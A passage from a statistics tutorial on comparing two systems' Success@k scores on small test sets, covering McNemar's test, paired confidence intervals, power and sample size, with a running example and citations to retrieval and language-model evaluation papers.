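### Comparison with a fixed value

The lower-bound argument is sound when the comparison value has no sampling error and was fixed before the test. Suppose a customer will accept system A only if its true success rate is above 50%. Because the 50% is a requirement, only A's score is uncertain. A's result is still borderline, because the Wilson lower bound of 50.2% is above 50% but the Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 49.7% is below it, consistent with the exact binomial test's p = 0.057. The requirement must be set before the test because anyone who has seen A's interval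 can choose a round number just below its lower end.

Chance level is another fixed value. Because its test set was small, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) recalculated its results by replacing each measured accuracy with its Wilson lower bound and then correcting for chance. The bounds averaged about eight or nine points below the measured accuracies.

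The chance level for Success@k can be high, as *The 99% Success Paradox* warns. It was 65% in the earlier example of 100 documents drawn at random from 1,000. A search engine that succeeds on 70 of 100 such queries has a Wilson lower bound of 60.4%, so the result is compatible with random selection. With 80 successes, the bound is 71.1%, so the engine is demonstrably better than chance.

A comparison of two systems can also have a fixed baseline value. If judges pick a winner for each item and the systems are equally good, each should win half of the items that are not ties. The 2025 paper *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* applies the same logic to right and wrong answers, considering only the problems that exactly one of two methods solved. The lower bound for the new method's share of these problems is above 50% in all six comparisons,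 ranging from 60.4% to 79.4%.

With so few items, the choice of statistical method can still change the conclusion. *IdeaReward* (2026) tested ways of selecting the best of several research ideas. Its method won 22 times, lost 10 times and tied 28 times against the selections of the model GLM-5.2. The bootstrap interval for the win rate starts at 53.1%, above the 50% baseline, but the exact test gives p = 0.0501, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

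### A lower bound on the difference

The solution is to compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two systems and check whether its lower end is above zero. The simplest 95% interval is the measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors of that difference. For A and B, this is 10 ± 13.7 points, so the data are compatible with A being anywhere from 3.7 points worse than B to 23.7 points better. A one-sided 95% lower bound does not show that A is better either, since it is 10 − 1.645 × 7 = −1.5 points.

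Robert Newcombe's method of 1998 works better with small sets and extreme scores because it builds on the two Wilson intervals. If A's interval has the lower limit l_A and B's has the upper limit u_B, the lower limit for the difference is

(p_A − p_B) − √((p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)²)

The square root combines the distance by which A's score may be too high with the distance by which B's may be too low. The lower-bound argument uses only the first of these. In each of the following comparisons, the leader's Wilson lower bound is above the other score, but Newcombe's interval for the difference includes zero:

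| Comparison | Successes | Leader's lower bound | Other score | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 and 50 of 100 | 50.2% | 50.0% | −3.7 to 23.2 |
| Best model and humans on toxic comments, El Assadi and colleagues | 39 and 33 of 45 | 73.8% | 73.3% | −3.4 to 29.4 |
| Theorem search engine and Google, right paper in first place, Alexander and colleagues | 27 and 18 of 111 | 17.3% | 16.2% | −2.5 to 18.6 |
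| Trained model and leaderboard baseline on DeepSWE, Mehta and colleagues | 49 and 35 of 113 | 34.6% | 31.0% | −0.2 to 24.4 |

The systems in each row worked on the same items, so a paired analysis could give narrower intervals. With the reranker that Alexander and colleagues added, the theorem search engine had 36 successes instead of 27. The interval for its lead over Google is then 4.9 to 27.0 points, so this version is better than Google at k = 1 even by the unpaired method.

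Some recent papers follow this rule. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares methods of training a web agent on 55 matched episodes, and calls a method "credibly better" only when the interval for the difference in success rates excludes zero. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) also computes intervals from task-by-task differences. These intervals are narrower than separate ones because the difficulty of each task cancels out.

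The lower bound on the difference can also show that a system is not much worse than another. Suppose that A is much cheaper to run than B, and the team decided in advance to switch to A if the lower bound was at least −5 points. The lower bound of −3.7 points meets that condition, although it does not show that A is better. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and the tolerated loss, here five points, is the margin. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) bases all its non-inferiority decisions on the lower bound of the difference, with each margin set before the tested methods were compared with the reference method and based partly on the size of the reference method's own benefit.

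Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use such bounds to track an AI system that repeatedly modifies itself. A modification must first pass an exact one-sided test against the current version. The procedure then computes a lower bound on the improvement and, if the bound is positive, adds it to a running total. Each bound applies to the difference between one version and the next, so the total is a valid lower bound on the improvement since the start, provided the error levels are strict enough to cover all the comparisons.

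## How should two systems be compared on the same items?

The comparison should go item by item, because only the discordant items, those on which exactly one system succeeds, show which system is better. For systems A and B, pairing the results by item lowers the p-value from 0.15 to between 0.046 and 0.078, depending on the test, so A's lead is borderline at the 0.05 level.

### Discordant items and the variance of the difference

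A query on which A and B both succeed or both fail does not favor either system. In the running example, the 26 discordant queries, on which only one system succeeds, split 18 to 8 in A's favor, whereas two equally good systems would split them evenly on average.

The other 74 queries still affect the size of the lead. If the same 18 and 8 came from a set of 1,000 queries, the evidence that A is better would be about as strong, but the lead would be one percentage point instead of ten.

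The variance of the lead follows from the same counts. Give each item a difference D, which is A's score minus B's. D is 1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds and 0 otherwise. If only A succeeds on b items and only B on c items, the mean of D is (b − c)/n. D² is 1 on every discordant item and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is (b + c)/n. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

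variance of D = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

standard error of the difference = √(variance of D / n)

For A and B, the variance is 0.26 − 0.01 = 0.25 and the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points, compared with seven from the unpaired formula. The paired error is smaller because the two systems tend to succeed on the same queries, which the covariance measures. If their successes were unrelated, both would succeed on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the queries. They both succeed on 42%, so the covariance is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12. Subtracting twice the covariance from the unpaired variance gives the same result, 0.24 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.25.

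Pairing narrows the uncertainty only when systems tend to succeed on the same items. If their successes were unrelated, 50 queries would be discordant and the standard error would again be 7.0 points. With 90 discordant queries, it would be 9.4 points. Most pairs of systems tend to fail on the same items, so a paired comparison usually needs fewer items.

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar's 1947 test assumes that if two systems are equally good, each discordant item is equally likely to be a hit for A or for B. The test needs only a hit or a miss from each system, so it works with any measure that has a cutoff. *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves* applies it to drug discovery, where two algorithms rank molecules and the discordant items are active molecules that only one algorithm selects for testing.

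The exact version uses the coin tosses directly. The probability of exactly x heads in 26 tosses is the number of ways to choose x items out of 26, divided by 2²⁶. Adding this up for x = 0 to 8 gives 3.8%, the chance that B would win eight or fewer. The two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.076, because an equally lopsided result in B's favor would also have counted.

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. A split of exactly 18 to 8 has a probability of 0.023 in each direction, so the p-value falls by 0.023 to 0.052.

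The chi-squared version replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

For A and B, McNemar's test gives z = 10/√26 = 1.961 and p = 0.0499. The square of z, 3.85, is the chi-squared statistic. The Wald test divides the measured difference by the standard error from the previous section, which gives 10/√25 = 2.0 and p = 0.046. The two tests differ because McNemar's formula uses the variance that the difference would have if the systems were equally good, which makes the term ((b − c)/n)² zero. Some textbooks also subtract 1 from b − c in McNemar's formula as a continuity correction, which raises p to 0.078.

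Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared these versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* by calculating how often each one finds a difference between equally good alternatives. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, success rates from 0% to 100% and five strengths of association between the paired results. They enumerated every possible outcome, so the error rates below contain no simulation noise. These rates are for 65 to 100 pairs and an intended error rate of 5%.

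| Version of McNemar's test | Average error rate | Highest error rate | p for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 4.8% | 5.4% | 0.050 |
| Mid-p | 4.2% | 4.95% | 0.052 |
| Exact | 2.6% | 3.7% | 0.076 |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 2.5% | 3.6% | 0.078 |

The exact test is conservative because discordant items come in whole numbers, so the p-value moves in jumps. With 26 discordant items, it drops from 0.076 for a split of 18 to 8 to 0.029 for 19 to 7. The exact test therefore rejects only when the split is 19 to 7 or more uneven, and its real error rate is 2.9% rather than 5%. The chi-squared test already rejects at 18 to 8, which gives it an error rate of 7.6%. With 25 discordant items, the chi-squared test's error rate is 4.3%. The number of discordant items varies from study to study, and the chi-squared test's error rate averages close to 5%.

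Fagerland and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. A breathing problem appeared in seven children and disappeared in one. The chi-squared test gives p = 0.034, the mid-p test 0.039 and the exact test 0.070. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test. They recommend the mid-p test, or the chi-squared test if small violations of the 5% level are acceptable. *TRIAGE*, a review of evaluation methods for clinical AI models, also describes the mid-p test as often preferred in small and moderate samples.

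For about 100 items, the mid-p test is a sensible default. The exact test's one advantage is that its error rate can never exceed the stated level. The mid-p test's error rate stayed below that level in every scenario that Fagerland and colleagues examined, but this is not guaranteed. The exact test's guarantee may justify its lower power when a false claim would have serious consequences.

### Why the two totals are not enough

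Totals of 60 and 50 are compatible with anything from 10 to 90 discordant queries, and the p-value depends heavily on the number:

| Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Standard error (points) | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 14 | 4 | 4.1 | 0.031 | 0.019 |
| 18 | 8 | 5.0 | 0.076 | 0.052 |
| 30 | 20 | 7.0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 40 | 9.4 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

With these totals, the exact test is significant at the 5% level if at most 20 queries are discordant. The limit is 24 for the mid-p test and 26 for the chi-squared test.

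Published results have the same gap. In the theorem search study, the new engine without its reranker put the right paper first for 27 of 111 queries, and Google did so for 18. These totals are consistent with an exact p-value anywhere from 0.004, if the engine succeeded on every query where Google did, to 0.23, if the two never succeeded on the same query.

When a paper omits the paired counts, a reader can sometimes rebuild the paired table from the reported p-value, as *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* describes. If the paper gives the totals and a chi-squared McNemar p-value, the reader can convert the p-value to z and calculate the number of discordant items as ((b − c)/z)², where b − c is the difference between the totals. For totals of 60 and 50 with p = 0.050, that is (10/1.96)², or about 26.

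When a paper publishes the discordant counts, they can show that a seemingly adequate evaluation set provides very little evidence. Sayani, Karwande and Bharadwaj (2026), in *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models*, tested whether a structured summary of a patient's history helps a model called Jev answer medical questions. They wrote 30 fictional patient cases with four questions each. Jev answered 108 of the 120 questions correctly from the case description alone and 112 with the summary added. The comparison depends on the six questions whose results changed: five went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

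The exact test gives p = 0.219 and mid-p gives 0.125. With six discordant items, the exact test is significant only if all six favor the same system (p = 0.031), and with five or fewer it cannot reach significance. Sayani and colleagues therefore call the result directionally positive but inconclusive.

Sayani and colleagues also point out that each case has four questions, so the 120 questions are not independent and five against one may be weaker evidence than it appears. For a larger study, they recommend intervals that allow for this grouping, or a bootstrap that resamples whole patients.

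### The paired bootstrap and the randomization test

Both of these methods replace a formula with repeated random draws from the results.

The paired bootstrap resamples queries as the bootstrap for a single score does, but it keeps A's and B's results on each query together, which preserves the correlation between them. For A and B, the middle 95% of the resampled differences runs from 0 to 20 points.

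The "shift" version of the bootstrap subtracts the average resampled difference from each resampled difference, so that they center on zero. The p-value is the fraction that are then at least as far from zero as the observed ten points, which is about 0.057 for A and B. Differences on 100 items come in whole points, so some resamples tie exactly with the observed difference, and these ties contribute about 0.022 of the p-value. Software that leaves them out would report about 0.036, which is below 0.05.

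The randomization test, also called the permutation test, assumes that if A and B are equally good, their names on any query are interchangeable. It swaps the two results on each query with probability one half, recomputes the difference and repeats. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

For Success@k, swapping the two systems' scores on a query changes nothing if the query is one of the 74 concordant ones, and reverses the sign of the difference if it is one of the 26 discordant ones. Each shuffle is therefore equivalent to 26 coin tosses, and the randomization test is a simulation of the exact McNemar test. Its p-value is 0.076, apart from a small error due to the limited number of shuffles. According to a formula in Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), *Statistical Significance Testing in Information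 Retrieval*, keeping that error to about 1% of a one-sided p-value of 0.05 takes 190,000 shuffles. The binomial formula gives the exact p-value without any shuffling.

The randomization test is useful when items come in groups, because it can swap the two systems' scores for a whole group at once, such as all four questions about one of Sayani and colleagues' patients. Unlike McNemar's test, it also handles the fractional scores that arise when each item's score is averaged over several runs.

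### What retrieval research found about the tests

Retrieval researchers have compared these tests on real evaluation results, mostly with averaged measures such as average precision. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, applied five tests to pairs of systems submitted to five rounds of TREC. The randomization test, the bootstrap and Student's t-test gave nearly the same p-values. The t-test works like the Wald test but uses Student's t distribution instead of the normal distribution.

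The other two tests were the sign test, which counts the queries on which each system is ahead, regardless of the margin, and the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks. Smucker and colleagues found that both were poor at detecting differences and could also produce false detections, and they recommended that researchers stop using them to compare average scores.

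That study used 50 queries per comparison. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Agreement Among Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2009), compared 18,820 pairs of systems on sets of as few as 10 queries. Among results with p-values below 0.5, the typical gap between the randomization test's p-value and the t-test's grew from 0.005 with 50 queries to 0.027 with 10. The bootstrap's p-values were systematically lower than the t-test's, and the difference was larger for smaller sets. Smucker and colleagues recommended the randomization test but found the t-test acceptable even for small sets.

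Agreement between tests does not prove them right, because nobody knows which of the real systems are truly better. Urbano and colleagues got around this by fitting a statistical model to the scores of two real systems, including the tendency of both to do well on the same queries, and using it to simulate scores on new queries. To measure false positives, they gave both systems the same distribution of scores. They ran about 1.7 million such comparisons for each combination of five measures and three set sizes (25, 50 and 100 queries).

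With 50 queries and an intended error rate of 5%, the t-test and the randomization test were both wrong 5% of the time. The bootstrap was wrong 5.9% of the time, but came closer to 5% with larger sets. The Wilcoxon and sign tests made too many errors with most measures and became less reliable as sets grew. Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test for comparing means and the randomization test for other statistics.

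Studies disagree about the bootstrap. *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* reports a different simulation, in which the bootstrap produced few false positives but had less power than the other tests. Urbano and colleagues object that this method simulates new ranked lists for the same queries, while researchers usually want to know how the same systems would do on new queries. This is a strong objection when the concern is item noise.

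None of these studies included Success@k. Urbano and colleagues' simulation used average precision, precision in the top ten, reciprocal rank (one divided by the rank of the first relevant result) and two measures that give more credit for relevant results near the top. All of these can take several values between 0 and 1, whereas Success@k can only be 0 or 1, and this difference changes some of the conclusions.

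With Success@k, every discordant query counts for exactly one success, so the objection that the sign test ignores the size of differences does not apply. *Confidence intervals for difference in proportions for matched pairs* notes that the sign test on binary results reduces to a McNemar-type test. For Success@k, the sign test, which retrieval researchers most often reject, is therefore the same as the randomization test they recommend. In the Wilcoxon test, all discordant queries share the same rank, and the usual normal approximation, without a continuity correction, also gives the chi-squared version of McNemar's test.

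The randomization test's accurate 5% error rate for graded scores does not carry over to binary ones. Shuffling graded scores produces a nearly continuous range of differences, but shuffling 26 discordant binary items can produce only 27 different values. The relevant error rates are those Fagerland and colleagues reported for the exact test, which averaged 2.6% in the larger sets and 0.9% with 10 to 30 pairs.

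The favorable result for the t-test carries over, at least to sets of about 100 items. The t-test on A and B gives p = 0.049. With exactly 100 items, the t-test and the chi-squared McNemar test agree on significance at the 5% level for every combination of discordant counts, so Fagerland and colleagues' error rates for the chi-squared test apply to both.

Urbano and colleagues also counted significant results that favored the worse system. With 50 queries and a true difference in average precision of only 0.01, about 7% of significant results did so. This error is more likely with Success@k, because a one-point difference is small relative to the measure's variability. With 100 queries, about 26 of them discordant, and a true difference of one point, about 29% of significant results would favor the worse system, according to a normal approximation.

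### An interval for the difference

A confidence interval shows how large A's lead might be, which a p-value does not. With the paired standard error, the Wald interval for the lead is 0.2 to 19.8 points. Like the Wald interval for a single score, it can have zero width, which happens here when the two systems succeed and fail on exactly the same items.

*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) compared ten methods on 9,100 combinations of true values with 10 to 100 pairs. The Wald intervals contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average, and almost never in the worst case. The method Newcombe favored for its simplicity contained it 96.7% of the time on average, and 90.3% in the worst case.

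It extends the unpaired Newcombe interval by adding a term for the correlation between the two systems. With l and u for the limits of each system's Wilson interval, the lower limit is

(p_A − p_B) − √((p_A − l_A)² − 2φ(p_A − l_A)(u_B − p_B) + (u_B − p_B)²)

The upper limit adds the corresponding root, with u_A − p_A in place of p_A − l_A and p_B − l_B in place of u_B − p_B. If both systems succeed on a items and both fail on d, the correlation is

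φ = (ad − bc − n/2)/√(successes of A × failures of A × successes of B × failures of B)

The n/2 term corrects for small samples. It applies only when ad is greater than bc, and φ is set to zero if subtracting n/2 would make the numerator negative. For A and B, φ is (42 × 32 − 18 × 8 − 50)/√(60 × 40 × 50 × 50) = 0.47. The paired interval runs from zero to 19.6 points, compared with −3.7 to 23.2 for the unpaired version.

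Toshiro Tango's interval, also from 1998, applies Wilson's idea to the difference. It keeps every possible true difference θ that the data do not reject, and its limits are the values of θ for which

(b − c − nθ)/√(n(2q + θ(1 − θ))) = ±1.96

Here q is the best estimate of the share of items on which only B succeeds, assuming that the true difference is θ. As Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, set out, it comes from a quadratic equation. With g = (2n − b + c)θ − b − c, the solution is

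q = (√(g² + 8ncθ(1 − θ)) − g)/(4n)

When θ is zero, the left side of Tango's equation becomes McNemar's z. Tango's interval therefore excludes zero exactly when the chi-squared McNemar test is significant. For A and B, the interval runs from zero to 20.2 points.

The simulation studies that Erdoğan and Gülhan review disagree on which interval is best, but in practice the good ones give similar results. *Paired contrasts*, part of the documentation for the R package ratesci, lists ten intervals for the 21 children with stem cell transplants. For the rise in breathing problems, Tango's interval is 2.6 to 51.7 percentage points and Newcombe's is 2.6 to 50.7. The Wald interval starts at 5.2, twice as far from zero. The documentation recommends a newer refinement of Tango's method, which gives 1.8 to 52.8.

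Sayani and colleagues give no interval for the effect of the patient summary on their 120 questions. Newcombe's method puts the effect between −1.3 and 8.6 percentage points, so the summary could be slightly harmful or could fix most of the 12 wrong answers. Even this interval ignores the grouping of questions by patient.

### Choosing the test beforehand

To the nearest tenth of a point, Tango's and Newcombe's intervals for A and B both start at exactly zero. With more decimals, Tango's starts just above zero and Newcombe's just below it. The p-values are spread around 0.05 in the same way:

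| Test | p for A and B |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0.046 |
| Student's t | 0.049 |
| McNemar, chi-squared | 0.050 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.052 |
| Bootstrap, shift version | 0.057 |
| McNemar, exact; also randomization and sign tests | 0.076 |
| McNemar, chi-squared with continuity correction | 0.078 |

A team that looks at this list before choosing a test can choose whether to report A as significantly better. Fixing the test, the significance level and the choice between one-sided and two-sided before the systems run prevents this. (Testing many systems or measures needs a further correction.) A fixed rule can also determine which version of the test to use. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses mid-p when fewer than 20 items are discordant and chi-squared otherwise. Under that rule, the chi-squared test applies to A and B, and A is significantly better with p = 0.0499.

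Fixing the rule in advance keeps the error rate at its stated level, but a p-value of 0.0499 is still not strong evidence. If A had failed on just one of the 18 queries that only it answered, all of these tests would give a p-value above 0.06.

We can also measure the strength of the evidence by comparing how probable the observed split is if the systems differ and if they are equally good. If A's true share of the discordant queries is 18/26, the value that fits the data best, a split of 18 to 8 is about seven times as probable as it would be if the systems were equally good. But nobody would have predicted exactly 18/26 beforehand. If every share from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the test, the split is only 1.6 times as probable if the systems differ as it is if they are equally good. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that A and B differed should now raise it to about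 61%.

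## How many items does a comparison need?

If two systems disagree as often as A and B do, it takes about 800 queries to detect a true gap of five percentage points reliably, and about 2,260 to detect a gap of three. With 100 queries, a test reliably detects only gaps of about 14 points or more. Queries that come in related groups each provide less evidence than independent ones, so a set of them must be larger.

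### Power and the sample-size formula

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing a real difference of that size one time in five.

Let δ be A's true lead and ψ the share of items that are discordant. The variance of the item-by-item difference is then ψ − δ², and the standard error of the measured lead is √((ψ − δ²)/n). The lead is significant if it comes out above 1.96 standard errors. Measured leads follow a bell curve around δ, and 80% of such a curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The test therefore has 80% power when δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

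n = 7.85 × (ψ − δ²)/δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For a five-point gap and 26% discordant items, n is 7.85 × (0.26 − 0.0025)/0.0025, or about 810. Solving for δ instead gives the minimum detectable difference for a set of fixed size:

δ = 2.80 × √(ψ/(n + 7.85))

With 100 items and two systems that get different results on 26% of them, the smallest difference in Success@k that a two-sided test at the 5% level can detect with 80% power is 13.8 points. It falls to 9.9 points with 200 items, 7.1 with 400 and 4.5 with 1,000.

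The number of items needed depends heavily on how often the systems disagree:

| True gap (points) | 10% discordant | 26% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,950 | 5,090 | 7,840 |
| 3 | 860 | 2,260 | 3,480 |
| 5 | 310 | 810 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 70 | 200 | 310 |
| 15 | impossible | 80 | 130 |

The formula uses a normal approximation, so the smallest item counts in the table are rough. The exact McNemar test also needs somewhat more items than the table gives, because its actual false positive rate is below 5%.

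If A's true lead is the ten points that the team measured, a new test on another 100 queries has only about a 52% chance of detecting it. This probability, called the test's power, is useful for planning the next test but adds no information about the first one. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* against judging a finished experiment by the power computed from its own result. That power is determined by the p-value, so a result with p = 0.05 always has a computed power of about 50%.

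The hard part of planning is guessing ψ. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Statistical Power in Retrieval Experimentation*, found that estimates of variability from past experience or trial experiments have wide margins of error. Suppose a team tries both systems on 30 queries and finds eight discordant ones. The 95% interval for ψ runs from 14% to 44%, so the team could need anywhere from about 440 to 1,390 queries to detect a five-point gap. Larger pilots estimate ψ more precisely. On the leaderboard of the reading test SQuAD 2.0, Card and colleagues found that how often two models agreed on the validation data correlated at 0.99 with how often they agreed on the test data.

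Adding queries until the result is good enough avoids the guess, but Webber and colleagues found that this procedure, though efficient, is biased toward finding both power and significance. Experimenters who use it therefore have to report that they did.

### How much pairing saves

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculates how many items 40 comparisons of language models need, with and without pairing. The unpaired formula gave a higher number in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. The factor is close to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. For A and B, ρ is 0.49. Detecting a true ten-point lead takes about 385 queries per system by the unpaired formula and 196 by the paired one.

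Two comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, show how much the correlation matters. The second- and third-ranked models were 1.73 points apart with a correlation of 0.93, so detecting the gap would take about 780 questions. The fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart, but their correlation was only 0.45, so detecting that slightly larger gap would take about 5,790.

Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, but Miller's sample-size formula explicitly assumes a paired analysis. In a worked example, Miller finds that detecting a three-point gap requires 969 questions, and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. That is far below the 2,260 for systems like A and B because the example treats each model's score on a question as its exact probability of success, with no run noise. If each model instead gave one right-or-wrong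 answer per question, the same assumptions would require nearly 3,900 questions. 1,000 items is therefore an optimistic target for detecting a three-point gap in Success@k results from a single run.

### Significant gains are too large

Low power also distorts the differences that a test detects. Suppose that A's true lead is five points and the standard error is also five, which is about right for 100 queries. The measured lead has to reach 9.8 points to be significant, so the test has a power of only 17%. Any significant lead for A is therefore at least about twice the true lead, and the average is 12.5 points, or 2.5 times the true lead. About 1% of the significant results put B ahead.

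The exaggeration comes from selection. All measured leads average five points, but the significance threshold removes the low ones. With 800 queries, the threshold falls to about 3.5 points. Most measured leads pass it, and the leads that pass average 5.6 points.

Card and colleagues use an idea from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin to show how small samples can exaggerate a result. In their example, 65% of people prefer one dialog system to its rival. A survey of 100 people has over 80% power to detect this preference, while a survey of 25 has about 30%. With 25 people, the smallest significant majority is 18, or 72%, so every significant survey in favor of the preferred system overstates its popularity. If researchers publish only significant results, the published figures will be exaggerated.

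A significant ten-point gain on 100 items therefore probably overstates the true gain, especially if earlier improvements on the same task were small. The paired interval for A's lead, from zero to about 20 points, does not correct for this selection.

### What existing test sets can detect

Card and colleagues compared the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result with the minimum detectable difference on several language-understanding tests, most of them from the GLUE benchmark. On WNLI, which has 147 items, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points for the comparison to have 80% power, but the average claimed gain was 1.7. MRPC and SST-2, with more than 1,700 items each, were also too small for their average gains of 0.6 points. RTE, with 3,000 items, was large enough because its claimed gains averaged 3.9 points and its minimum detectable difference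 was 1.2. These gains were often measured against baselines weaker than the best model, so future gains would probably be smaller.

When an event is rare, a large relative improvement can be a small absolute difference. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a newer one that halves this rate, a difference of half a percentage point. Across eight safety test sets, the power to detect this difference ranged from about 15% with 250 prompts to 59% with 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,680 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test. That calculation is unpaired, so running both models on the same prompts could reduce the number. A test set too small for this comparison can still be large enough to put an upper limit on one model's harm rate.

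*Music I Care About* (2026) found that the detectable gap on a music-perception benchmark fell from 30 points with 15 questions to 8 with 150 and 2 with 1,500. The detectable gap would be larger for a benchmark run once, because each of the paper's comparisons combined the scores from ten random subsets of the stated size.

Large leaderboards have the same problem when the leading models are close together. Kotawala calls a pair of models resolved if a test of the benchmark's actual size would have at least 80% power to detect a true gap as large as the displayed one. This requires a measured gap of at least 2.80 standard errors, which is a stricter standard than significance. Comparing five models on four tests from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard gave 40 pairs, of which 11 were unresolved. All seven gaps of two points or less were unresolved, as were four of the ten between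 two and five points, but none of the 23 larger ones. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs of neighbors were unresolved, even though the test has 12,032 questions.

One of the 11 pairs was 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items, about half the number required by the 80% standard. The chi-squared McNemar test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054. A and B are in almost the same position, with 100 of the 196 queries required. "Unresolved" means that a benchmark of that size would often miss a gap like the one observed. It does not overturn a significant result or mean that two models are equal.

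*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends stating the minimum detectable difference when comparing a language model with a quantized copy, which stores its numbers at lower precision to save memory. This would help with any small evaluation set, since readers could see how large a difference the test could detect.

### No significant difference does not mean equal

With 100 queries, the test has 17% power to detect a real five-point lead, so it misses such a lead 83% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore likely whether the true lead is zero or five points.

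*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) tested ways of storing a language model's memories and found a difference of 0.009 between two of them on 172 items (p = 0.46). The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more, nearly four times as large. Detecting a difference of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items. The paper concludes that its data cannot distinguish an effect too small to detect from no effect.

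To show that two systems, A and B, perform about equally well, a team needs an equivalence test. Before running the systems, it chooses the largest difference that would not matter, say five points. It then has to reject both the possibility that A is more than five points worse than B and the possibility that A is more than five points better. If the team tests each at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −5 and +5 points.

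A hundred queries are too few to meet that requirement at the usual level of disagreement. With 26 discordant queries, the 90% interval extends 8.4 points to either side, so the result would fail even if both systems succeeded on 55 queries. If A and B have the same true success rate, a team needs about 890 queries for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points. A ten-point margin reduces that to about 220, but few teams would call systems ten points apart equivalent.

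*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests with bounds fixed in advance to check whether a model's dispositions have changed. It also compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. A method that finds a difference between these samples is faulty.

### How retrieval research settled on fifty queries

Retrieval researchers debated how many test queries, which they call topics, an evaluation needs long before language models existed. In 1975, Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen wrote that fewer than 75 topics were "of no real value", that 250 were minimally acceptable, and that some purposes called for more than 1,000 (recounted in Sakai, 2015, *Topic set size design*). In a 1979 report, researchers doubted that anyone could collect 1,000 and considered 500. In practice, sets of 50 to 100 became normal.

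In *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, Buckley and Voorhees (2000) advised researchers who measure precision in the top ten to use many more than 50 queries or to require a very large difference. In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) used TREC results to estimate how often a comparison would come out differently on another topic set of the same size. They measured this for sets of up to 25 topics, extrapolated to larger sets, and found higher error rates than they had anticipated. In 2009 Voorhees split 100 topics in half, compared the statistically significant results from each half, and concluded that a set of 50 topics was "clearly too small" for precision in the top ten. Success@10 uses the same ten results but records only whether any of them is relevant, so there is little reason to expect it to need fewer queries.

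Power analysis explains these findings. Sakai calculates that 34 topics give 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, conventionally called medium. For Success@k with 26% discordant queries, an effect of that size is a lead of about 23 points. A ten-point lead is only a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally called small, although most developers would be very pleased with it.

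Zobel, Webber and colleagues (2011), in *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure*, conclude that fifty queries reliably show only relatively large effects and that even a hundred are almost certainly too few to show a small but consistent improvement. They suspect that small sets held back progress because researchers could not demonstrate such improvements. They note that search companies had sets of several thousand queries.

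Companies could do this partly because they judged only a few documents for each query. Webber and colleagues found that, for the same effort, judging many topics shallowly gives more statistical power than judging a few deeply. *Evaluation Over Thousands of Queries* (Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues, 2008) tested the idea with more than 1,800 queries at TREC. Up to a point, more queries with fewer judgments were as reliable as fewer queries with more judgments and took less effort. Total effort could fall by 95% with no appreciable increase in errors. Success@k suits this approach because documents below rank k don't need to be judged.

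### Items that come in groups

All the numbers so far assume independent items. Questions about the same document, or variants of one problem, tend to succeed or fail together. For m items in a group, each with variance σ² and a correlation of r between any two of them, the variance of their total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)r)

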